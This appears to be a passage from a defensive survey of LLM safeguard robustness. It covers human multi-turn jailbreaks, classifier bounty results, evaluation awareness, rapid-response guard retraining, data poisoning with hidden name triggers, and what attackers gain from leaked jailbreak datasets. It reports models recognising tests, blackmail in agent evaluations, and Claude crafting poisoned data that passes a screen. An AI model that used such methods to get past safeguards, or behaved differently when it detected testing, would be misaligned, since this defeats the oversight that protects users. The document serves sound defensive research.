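Unlike a fixed test set, an attacker can respond when a safeguard blocks an attempt. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red-teamers with six automated attack methods on 240 harmful requests. Each person had up to 30 minutes per attempt. Against one defence, people succeeded on 75.4% of the requests, while at least one automated method succeeded on 10.0%. For the other two defences tested the same way, people's success rates were 43 and 20 percentage points higher than those of the automated methods combined.

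This comparison doesn't isolate human ingenuity, because people could hold a conversation with the model while the automated attacks were limited to a single message. Real users can hold conversations too, so the lower figures described a less realistic threat. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* observes that people often find simple attacks that automated pipelines miss. It calls for benchmarks that track what people find with different amounts of resources.

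A model could look much safer in a test that allows attackers only one try than in a test that allows several. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as improving but imperfect, and reports that attackers who had ten tries at prompt injection still succeeded about half the time against major models. If the tries were independent, that would be a success rate of about 7% per try.

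Reports of adaptive testing therefore need to state how much effort the testers put in. Using usage logs and testers' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimate that testing of Anthropic's first prototype most likely took 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The figure of more than 3,000 hours given for that prototype is near the bottom of this range. If every hour were equally productive, finding no universal jailbreak in 3,242 hours would suggest a rate below about one per 1,080 hours.

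Some testers find more in an hour than others, though. Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage system like their final design but without probes. Participants in the paid programme found no jailbreak that answered every target question in as much detail as an unguarded model. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The programme's result therefore reflects its participants' abilities, and a more capable attacker could achieve more.

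Adaptive testers also find faults outside the classifier. One report to Sharma and colleagues seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the apparent jailbreak came from a software error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. More training data would not have fixed this error.

Many of the other high-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some testers reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, and others obtained very long answers that matched many items on the marking scheme. If a developer labelled all of these attempts as harmful and trained on them, the classifier would learn to block a lot of harmless text. People need to review winning attempts before anyone adds them to a training set.

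### When the classifier lacks the necessary information

Collecting more attacks can't help a classifier that isn't given the information it needs. A classifier that reads only answers, for example, has to score an answer the same whether the request was harmless or harmful, however many labelled examples it trains on. Testing it on attack families left out of training can reveal this failure, but fixing it requires giving the classifier the request as well.

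After Anthropic switched to a classifier that reads requests and answers together, which needed no special training, the rate of serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand queries. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as cutting successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on 15 vulnerabilities, 13 in the older design and 2 in the newer one. If both designs were equally vulnerable and the 15 were scattered at random over all 921,000 queries, the newer design would have 2 or fewer about 25% of the time.

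Later results strengthen the case. The two-stage system, which also reads requests and answers together, had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the first version of the new design. Together, the two had seven in 795,000, and the chance of a result at least that favourable without any real improvement falls to about 8%. The combined figures are rough because the later test used different questions and a different payment scheme.

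The older classifiers also protected a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the newer one protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect, since earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. It could matter more that the newer design used a larger model to read answers, so some of the improvement may come from size.

Attackers also needed more time to break the newer system, which is consistent with the rates. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on every target question in the older system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one in the newer system, after 100 hours.

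### Models that recognise tests

Refusal training can also overfit by teaching the model what a safety test looks like, and the model may then behave more carefully when it encounters one. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use *evaluation awareness*. If this affects refusals, the model will appear safer in tests than it is with real users. Testing on a held-out attack family won't reveal the problem if its prompts also look like a test.

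Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this ability in the activations of six open models. They wrote 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activations between the two as a probe direction. At the best layer of each model, the probe separated everyday chat requests from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7.

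The developers of the Olmo 3 models publish versions from each stage of training, so Heidari and colleagues could track how the signal changed during training. It was present in the base models, grew stronger after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then levelled off. For the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any written sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base version to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

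These results don't show that harmful examples teach models to recognise tests. The training stages covered general skills as well as safety, and Heidari and colleagues did not vary the amount of safety data. Benchmark questions also differ from everyday requests in subject and style, so the probe may partly detect text that reads like an exam.

Models mention being tested much more often in some tests than in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 said it might be in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in production traffic. Simulated deployments, which imitate real use, came much closer to the production figure. However, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that a preview version of Claude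 Opus 4.5 did not often say it believed it was in a safety evaluation.

A model's written output is an unreliable guide to what it has recognised. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, prompts with a strong internal signal were hardly more likely to produce a written remark about testing. Other measures also conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's own report, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors, while one of Anthropic's automated tools gave the opposite result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

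A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.5 and repeated several tests. In three tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents, two results stayed the same, and in the third, blackmail became slightly more common under some versions of the suppression. The model also did worse on tests of deception and of agreeing with users' false beliefs, but suppressing random signals sometimes had effects of a similar size. Anthropic concluded that awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on the deception and agreement tests. But it stopped using the agent tests as its main evidence on harmful agent behaviour, because the model recognised them so often.

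A developer can check whether recognition affects refusals by writing each harmful request in two forms, one styled like a benchmark prompt and the other like an everyday user's message. Both forms must ask for the same thing equally clearly. Suppose that in a test of 300 pairs, the model refuses only the benchmark form in 24 pairs and only the everyday form in 6. If the form made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The developer should then rely on the refusal rate for the everyday forms and add both harmful and harmless requests in that style to the training data.

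## Adding newly observed attacks to the training set

Attackers keep finding jailbreaks that a deployed safeguard misses. Each success gives the developer a harmful example of a kind the dataset lacked, and the developer can use it to update the safeguard in six steps:

1. Detect the attack that got through.
2. Generate variants of it.
3. Add harmless requests that resemble it.
4. Retrain the safeguard.
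5. Recalibrate the blocking threshold.
6. Retest on the new attack, older attacks and harmless requests.

An update can close a gap in a safeguard within a day, starting from a few dozen examples or even one. But attackers supply some of the new training data, and retraining can undo earlier improvements.

### Learning from one observed attack

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much a defender can learn from a handful of attacks. They chose six jailbreak strategies, including encoding a request, hiding it in an unrelated writing task and leading up to it over several messages. For each strategy, they used a language model to turn an observed example into 1,000 variants that took the same approach but asked for other harmful things. They mixed these variants with an equal number of harmless user requests and used the mix to fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a classifier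 that screened requests for three assistants.

With one observed example of each attack strategy, the success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using the same strategies and more than 15-fold for those using altered versions, such as a different code. The altered versions still belong to the observed attack families, so the 15-fold figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new family.

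In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the observed attacks and their variants, and the system blocked any request that fitted one. This defence cut the success of the same strategies more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its advantage on altered versions than the fine-tuned classifier did.

Retraining also shifts a classifier's scores, which is why the fifth step matters. For example, a threshold of 0.5 might flag 2 in 1,000 harmless requests before an update and 12 in 1,000 afterwards. If raising the threshold to 0.8 brings the figure back to 2, the developer can then see whether the new version catches more attacks without flagging more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier's threshold this way, so the improvement can't come mainly from blocking more requests of every kind.

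However, they set that threshold on the training data. A classifier has learned to allow the harmless requests in that data, so the same threshold may block more harmless requests from new users. The harmless requests used for training and testing also came from the same public collection, and Peng and colleagues accept that some of the improvement may come from adapting to it. A developer can avoid both problems by setting the threshold on recent harmless traffic kept out of training.

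### Why variants help more than copies

Peng and colleagues also changed the number of variants while keeping the training set the same size. Greater variety lowered the average attack success rate across the same and altered strategies: it was 12% when they filled the set with repeated copies of the observed attacks and about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy.

In the word-counting classifier from earlier, 1,000 copies of the observed request give any word in it an initial upward push of 500, whether or not the word has anything to do with the attack. If the same word appears in only 10 of 1,000 variants, the push is 5. A feature of the strategy that appears in every variant still gets a push of 500, so the classifier learns the strategy instead of the topic of one request.

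A large archive of older attacks can't provide that push if none of them uses the new strategy. This is why 24 examples of the missing attack types helped Akhi's classifier more than thousands of familiar ones. Peng and colleagues did not compare generated variants with an equally large set of real attacks that used the same strategy. Real ones might work as well or better, but developers rarely have a thousand of them in the first days of a new attack.

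The number of variants mattered more than the quality of the model that generated them. Going from copies to 1,000 variants cut the attack success rate by about 90%, while going from the weakest model to the strongest cut it by about 40%, though not steadily.

Rapid response starts only after an attack has worked and someone has noticed, a limit that better variants can't remove. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges or begins with minor harms. If a single answer could enable a catastrophe, a response that follows the first successful attack may come too late.

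### A guard model updated in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an update loop at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese technology company. Since April 2026, the loop has been the main way the company updates its 1.7-billion-parameter commercial guard model. It deals with two kinds of failure. In one, attackers put a familiar harm into an unfamiliar form, such as classical Chinese. In the other, users ask in plain language for something harmful that the guard never learned about, such as help with gambling.

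Plain requests are hard to detect because nothing about their form looks like an attack. The system therefore also looks for unfamiliar subjects. It converts each conversation $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ that represents its meaning, then computes

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'} \big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big)$$

where the sum covers the $k = 10$ most similar training examples $x'$. The score is the average distance to them. The system treats a conversation as unusual if it scores above 99% of the training examples, which means that about one in a hundred familiar conversations will qualify by chance. It alerts staff only when at least 30 unusual conversations form a cluster, and staff decide whether the cluster represents a new harm.

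Once staff confirm a threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models write about 4,000 records, half of them harmless. For a new disguise, the system applies the disguise to both harmful and harmless requests, and 20% to 30% of the harmless ones must be close to the boundary between harmless and harmful. For a new harm, all of the harmless requests must be close to that boundary. In the gambling data, some of the harmless requests ask for material that discourages gambling.

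The system then discards many of the records that the current guard handles well. The guard judges each record eight times, and a record counts as hard if any verdict is wrong or the average confidence is 0.8 or lower. The system keeps every hard record and some easy ones, up to 50% of the number of hard records for the label the guard handles better and up to 25% for the other label.

In the round for role-play attacks, the published totals imply 1,104 hard harmless records and 570 hard harmful ones. Adding 276 easy harmless records and 285 easy harmful ones brings the total to 2,235. This table compares the guard before the update with versions trained on all the new records or only on the selected ones.

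| Role-play round | New records | Attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | None | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| All new records | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Selected records | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The old guard already caught nearly all role-play attacks, but it did so by flagging two-thirds of harmless role-play too, so the harmless half of the data probably accounted for most of the improvement in this round. For gambling, the share of harmful requests the guard caught rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and its false-positive rate fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

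Using 44% fewer records made almost no difference to the role-play results, but dropping all the easy records did. Ming and colleagues report that training on hard records alone cost 8 to 9 points of F1 in both rounds. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that counts missed attacks and false alarms together:

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of harmless requests flagged, and $FN$ the number of attacks missed. The next table shows F1 for each threat over six updates, with threats listed in the order they entered the training data.

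| Threat | At the start | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation about physical dangers | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical disguises | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

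Updates for other threats raised a threat's score by 3 to 11 points before its own update, which then raised the score by another 11 to 74 points. For mathematical disguises, five rounds of data on other threats raised the score less than half as much as one round of data on those disguises.

An update loop can only fix failures it detects. AdaptiveGuard, another self-updating guard, retrains only when a detector marks prompts as abnormal. The two misinformation threats look like ordinary text and never triggered retraining, and AdaptiveGuard scored 18.8 and 70.1 on them.

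A typical round at Sangfor takes 16 hours, about two of which need staff. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. Two of the six rounds took about 24 hours because they needed a corrective stage of reinforcement learning. In two months, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little available text, because the generating models write that language poorly.

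These results come from the company's own product and mostly from its own traffic. Ming and colleagues also tested the guard on three published attack methods that use the same kinds of disguise, and it scored between 92.4 and 97.1. The guard is therefore less likely to have learned only the quirks of the company's data, though these tests still cover only familiar families of attack.

In the role-play round, the corrective stage raised scores on all five threats learned so far but lowered the score on mathematical disguises, which were not yet in the training data, from 73.2 to 68.7. This result comes from a single run, but it fits the concern that more training on known attacks can weaken detection of unknown ones.

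### When old answers and labels go stale

Developers who retrain every few weeks will want to reuse old records. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the target answers for refusal training go out of date. *Specification staleness* occurs when the developer changes its rules but the answers still follow the old ones. *Capability staleness* occurs when a weaker model wrote the answers, so training on them may make a newer model worse.

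Irpan and colleagues instead train a model on harmful requests that it refuses when they are plain but answers when they are wrapped in a jailbreak. The target answer for the wrapped request is the model's own refusal of the plain one. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also answered substantially fewer harmless requests that look harmful, because they had added no data to prevent this.

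To test whether training on an older model's answers makes a newer model less capable ("capability staleness"), they also trained Gemma 3 on answers from Gemma 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the jailbreak tests, training on old answers sometimes worked better than training on fresh ones and sometimes worse. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered significantly more harmless requests after training on the old answers. But training on old answers consistently led to lower scores on a broad test of knowledge.

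The evidence against using old answers was clearer for sycophancy (agreeing with false claims). In those tests, the old answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much weaker model, and fresh answers gave better overall results for every model tested. Irpan and colleagues suggest that a gap of one model generation may be too small to do damage consistently. A developer can therefore probably reuse last year's refusals for a while, provided the rules haven't changed and someone tests the model's general abilities.

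Even a model's own answers can do damage if they stay fixed throughout training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared answers that a model wrote once, before training, with answers that it kept writing anew as it trained. In the second method, the model answers the wrapped request $\tilde{x}$, and a frozen copy of the original model judges each token $y_t$ as a reply to the plain request $x$:

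$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

A large $\delta_t$ means that the wrapper made a token likely that the frozen copy would not have written, and training makes such tokens rarer. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods cut the success rate from 32–38% to 0–4%. But training on fixed answers reduced gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single-digit accuracy on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following. The second method preserved much more of the model's ability but required more computing. The damage from fixed answers varied widely between models, so a developer who tests only one could miss it.

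A safety classifier is trained on labels rather than target answers, but labels can also become outdated. If a company decides to allow questions that it used to block, every old example of those questions trains the classifier to keep blocking them. Old jailbreaks are still somewhat useful as training data because someone may try them again.

### Losing earlier detection

Retraining on new data can also make a safeguard lose abilities it already had. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The attack success rate against WildGuard, one of the three, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four benchmarks. When they added a penalty for disturbing the internal activations that separate harmful from harmless prompts, the rate instead fell to 3.6%.

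The study is only indirect evidence about updates, because the new data contained no attacks and did not teach the guards to classify anything. Its most dramatic result, a fall in one guard's refusals from 85% to 0%, rests on 20 prompts and a keyword search. On the same 20 prompts, Llama Guard's refusals rose from 5% to 15%.

Sangfor's loop avoids most forgetting by retraining from the base model each time on the selected records from every round so far. The score for classical Chinese fell by only 0.4 points over the five rounds after the update that targeted it. Because each round starts from the base model, a bad batch has no effect on later models once the developer removes it from the data. Retraining takes more computing as the data grows, which is another reason to discard records that add little.

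General performance still fluctuated. On one of the six public benchmarks, F1 fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the gambling round, a drop that a developer testing only the new threat would have missed. The score had recovered to 76.8 by the end.

### Generated examples with the wrong label

A variant gets the same label as the attack it imitates, but the model generating it may leave out the harmful request. Peng and colleagues found many such failures. In one case, the model was supposed to write a jailbreak about making a bomb but instead wrote a prompt asking how to build a warning device for a community emergency plan. In another, the topic was breaking into a network, but the encoded text was a question about keeping access to the network secure.

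The training data labels both as attacks, and enough records like these would teach a classifier to block the wrapper or the encoding itself.

Ming and colleagues check labels with a language model that is given instructions written for each threat, because a general question about harm can't separate advice on gambling from advice against it. They send mislabelled records back to the generating model for repair. The checking model can make the same mistakes as the generating model, especially if both are weak in the same language, so people still need to read some of the records.

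### Poisoned examples

*Poisoning* means planting examples in training data so that the trained system fails in a chosen way. Update loops are vulnerable to it because attackers write some of the examples the developer collects, and generating variants multiplies any poisoned ones. In Peng and colleagues' main experiment, one observed attack could lead to 1,000 training records. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can poison this kind of pipeline to make the retrained classifier block chosen types of harmless request or miss jailbreaks.

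A developer who trains a test model on each new batch of data separately can still miss poisoned data, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers from a copy of the model that had instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the normal model had written for prompts without that name. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

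Their explanation is that in the first dataset the number task and the name always occur together, so training has no reason to connect German with the name. The clean lists show the same task without the influence of the German instruction, which leaves the name as the best predictor. A simple regression model gives the share of the hidden trait that the trained model shows when it sees the name:

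$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poison to 1 for clean data that closely matches it. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives $L = 0.03$. Adding 10,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.69, while adding 10,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

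The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction to do whatever passes the grading. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the figure rose to 15.7% under the same instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

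These experiments used two small language models and a simple image classifier, and none involved updating a guard model. They still matter for update loops because developers deliberately add harmless requests that match the attacks in subject and form, and these requests could act like the clean data in the experiments. The safer test is to train on the whole merged dataset.

Screening each record for harmful content has limits too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues asked Claude to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a safety screen. Claude succeeded after repeated attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play.

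### Checks before accepting a batch

The first check is on origin, so each record should list the source of the observed attack, the model that generated the variant and the date. The developer can then limit how much of a batch comes from one source and delete every example derived from an attack that turns out to be suspect. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing formatting that identifies a source before mixing data, but they have not tested whether this helps.

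The developer should then remove close copies and count the distinct attacks that remain, since a batch of 4,000 records may contain only a few. When splitting the data, the developer should keep variants of one attack in the same split.

People need to check the labels, especially on the records nearest the boundary. Reading 100 records chosen at random from a batch of 4,000 will usually catch widespread errors. If 80 labels are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 13%. But if an attacker has planted 10 records, that chance rises to about 78%, so a random sample is a poor defence against poisoning. Staff should read every observed attack before the system generates variants from it, which is practical when there are only 30.

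Finally, the developer checks for regression. After training on the merged data and resetting the threshold, the developer compares versions on the new attack, saved attacks from earlier rounds, an attack family kept out of training, and recent harmless traffic. Sangfor releases a version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. That rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a guard that lost 4 points on an old threat in each of six rounds would pass every time and end up 24 points worse. Comparing each score with the best from any earlier version is safer.

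A minimum F1 can also let through a guard that raises too many false alarms. On a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, a guard that catches every attack but blocks 10% of harmless requests scores 95.2 and passes. Separate limits on missed attacks and false alarms would reject that guard. When a batch fails, the developer can leave out the records from one origin at a time and retrain to find which records caused the failure.

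## Estimating what an attacker gains from the dataset

A dataset that passes the checks above could still help someone attack the safeguard or another company's model, so the developer also has to consider who might obtain it. How much an attacker gains depends on what they could do without the dataset. A jailbreak that only the developer has seen could help them a great deal, but one that anyone can find on Reddit adds nothing.

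Leakage means useful help that reaches attackers through the dataset. It is *demonstrated* if someone has used that kind of material to attack a model or remove its safeguards, whether in an experiment or in real misuse. It is *plausible* if there is a good argument that someone could, but no recorded case. For example, *PatchBench* (2026) discourages people from using its dataset to train models to comply with harmful requests. This warning is a sensible precaution against plausible leakage, but it does not report that anyone has trained a model this way.

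### Requests reveal the least

An attacker learns nothing from most harmful requests, because someone who wants to commit fraud already knows what to ask. Many records also aren't requests. Markasserithodi and colleagues took their training requests from BeaverTails, a public dataset of more than 330,000 prompts and answers with safety labels, and had to filter out a significant portion of its unsafe prompts because they were statements or opinions.

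Requests written by experts may be an exception, because a list of detailed questions about a weapon could show a beginner which steps are difficult and in what order to tackle them. This is plausible, but there is no well-documented case of it. Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem in their bounty programme by choosing target questions that were not hazardous in themselves.

### Wrappers that work on other systems

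An attack wrapper can be worth more than a request because it may *transfer*, meaning it also works on systems it wasn't written for. *Do Anything Now* (2023) measured transfer using 1,405 jailbreaks shared online. The researchers grouped similar jailbreaks and took five from each of the 11 largest groups. They combined these 55 jailbreaks with 390 questions in areas that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed, then tried them on six models. On the one website that recorded the intended target, about 93% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

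| Model | Success with no jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The first column is high because some questions asked for things like legal advice or political campaign material, which the models often provided anyway. On PaLM 2, the average jailbreak raised success by less than 3 points and the best one by 38. This shows that jailbreaks can transfer, but an attacker who obtains a large collection gains mainly from its few best entries.

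Those models are now obsolete. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download, using 264 harmful requests in both plain form and versions disguised by 11 published attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average increase was about 21 points for the three smaller models, which had up to 31 billion parameters. If all eight models count equally, the average increase for the five larger ones must have been close to zero.

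Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have refused because they recognised the wrapper, or they may have failed to understand the disguised request. The automated judge also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. The difference between large and small models is tentative because the sample includes only eight models.

Small models also vary in how often attack prompts work on them. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports tests of prompts taken or adapted from online forums, code repositories, public datasets and research papers. The prompts worked in 49 of 53 completed tests on a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, 36 of 52 on a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 8 of 55 on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. More than a quarter of the tests on these models timed out, so the true rates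 could be somewhat different.

Jailbreaks can also transfer from weak models to strong ones. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast episode from September 2026, covers jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked on leading commercial systems. Such examples don't show how often this happens.

### How long a published jailbreak keeps working

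*Do Anything Now* also compares three dated versions of GPT-3.5. On average, the 55 jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. The oldest group of jailbreaks had been online since January, so a public jailbreak could apparently stay useful for at least five months.

The November version often refused even to add one and one when the request was inside a wrapper that no longer worked. This suggests that OpenAI had taught the system to recognise the wrappers, which is the shortcut described earlier. Automatic rewording recovered about 30% to 50% of the lost success. Less common jailbreaks also became much weaker, but 3 of the 129 the researchers sampled still worked more than 80% of the time.

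*JailbreakRadar* (2024) found a similar change when it repeated its attacks every two weeks. All but one became less successful after an update to GPT-3.5 in February 2024. The exception revises its prompt in response to the model's replies, so the model had no fixed text to learn.

Some attackers seem to know that publicizing a jailbreak makes it stop working sooner. According to *Do Anything Now*, Discord users asked others not to post certain jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One group of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

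Developers can respond to jailbreaks faster now than in 2023, sometimes within a day, as Sangfor's update loop shows. The most valuable jailbreaks in a leaked dataset are therefore those that still work against some models. These include jailbreaks the owner has collected but not yet fixed, and ones the owner has fixed but other companies have never seen.

### Harmful answers as knowledge

A harmful answer may contain dangerous knowledge. The danger is greatest where lack of information holds attackers back more than lack of money or materials. Maple and colleagues use this as one test of how sensitive their results are. They look especially closely at weapons of mass harm because specialised knowledge is a barrier to the worst outcomes.

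The answer also has to be correct. Sharma and colleagues point out that people without expertise usually can't check scientific claims and would need reliable, detailed help with most steps in a complex process. Conversations with a 2022 chatbot are unlikely to provide that help. Developers now use capable models with no refusal training to generate answers for training classifiers, so those answers could come much closer to providing it.

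There is no well-documented case of someone causing harm with an answer taken from a safety dataset. It could plausibly happen, and how much that matters depends heavily on the topic. A dataset of a million insults would give an attacker almost nothing, but even one correct answer about a nerve agent could be too dangerous to include.

### Harmful answers as training data

Harmful answers can also teach a model to stop refusing, as researchers have demonstrated with published safety data. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), a study of how models represent safety internally, fine-tuned models on the BeaverTails training set in a harmful setting. *UniGuard* used the same dataset for defence, combining it with three other public datasets to get the 1,000 cases that trained its guard model.

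Outside research, people share *uncensored models*, which answer harmful requests because they lack effective safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of them on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. The creators of 637 models listed their training data. By the paper's count, 454 of those models (71%) used datasets with harmful content, and the other 183 used data with refusals and similar material removed.

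Lin and colleagues tested 12 of the models made by training or fine-tuning. These models answered 78% of 55 harmful requests, compared with 21% for the models they came from. The researchers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so some answers may not have been useful to an attacker.

These results show that people who remove safeguards want harmful answers, but not that they get those answers from safety research. Lin and colleagues identified 398 datasets with harmful content. Language models generated 55 of them, 28 came from websites and chat services, and 28 combined or reused parts of existing harmful datasets. Some of the rest may have started as safety data, but we can't tell how many from these counts.

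Attackers also have methods that need no harmful answers, such as *abliteration*, which suppresses the internal signal that leads a model to refuse. Twelve models altered this way answered 68% of the requests, up from 13% before the change.

Attackers who do retrain a model may need very little data. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo protections meant to make open-weight models resist harmful changes. For an attacker retraining a model, a leak of 100,000 harmful answers may therefore be little more useful than a leak of 100, so a developer can't assume that releasing only a small sample is safe.

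### Labels and scores

Labels that marked the successful messages would save an attacker most of the work of finding the ones worth trying. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, 2.8% of messages broke a model, so an unlabelled copy would contain about 35 failures for every success.

A classifier's scores reveal more than its verdicts. Suppose a classifier blocks every request that scores above 0.5. An attacker who knows only that it blocked two versions of a request can't tell which came closer to getting through. If the dataset also gives their scores, 0.93 and 0.61, the attacker can see that the second did. With enough scored records, an attacker could train an imitation of the classifier and test attacks on it without the developer seeing the failed attempts.

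Maple and colleagues keep the thresholds and prompts of their automated judge private for a similar reason. They argue that people could tune a model to satisfy a public judge without making the model more robust, but they don't measure the size of this effect. This leakage is plausible, but retraining shifts a classifier's scores, so leaked scores become a less accurate guide to the current system with each update.

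### Attack distillation

*Attack distillation* means training a model on collected attacks so that it can write new ones. Blocking exact copies of the collected attacks doesn't stop the new ones. But if they only vary ideas from the training data, a safeguard that has learned those attack families may still catch them.

The measured benefit of collected attacks is modest. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) describes a model trained to write attacks. Without an initial training stage meant to teach it about jailbreaks, its success rate and the variety of its attacks were each about a tenth lower. That comparison tests one training stage in one system, so it can't show how much each additional attack would help. Nobody appears to have published a learning curve for attackers like the one Wu and Wei produced for probes.

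Other results suggest that an attacker can manage without a large collection:

- **One example:** Peng and colleagues used a language model to turn one observed attack into 1,000 variants, with no special training.
- **A description:** Sharma and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to write new attacks. They used these attacks as part of the training data for their prototype's classifiers.
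- **Plain requests:** The attacking model that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained started with plain requests from BeaverTails and learned from a reward for rewrites that got past its target.

All three projects did this for defence, but an attacker could use the same abilities. The projects also suggest that a publication may still be useful to attackers without its prompts, since a clear description of a new idea could be enough for a capable language model.

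A large collection would help an attacker most if it contained many successful attacks from families that are not yet public. It could save the attacker the work of discovering those ideas, and the attacking model could combine them. This kind of leakage is plausible, and developers should take it more seriously for private red-teaming data than for another copy of jailbreaks from public forums.

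### The Constitutional Classifiers bounty programme

The bounty programme for Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers tested what motivated people could do with public knowledge and their own ideas. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 per report. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a report after learning which of their answers had passed.

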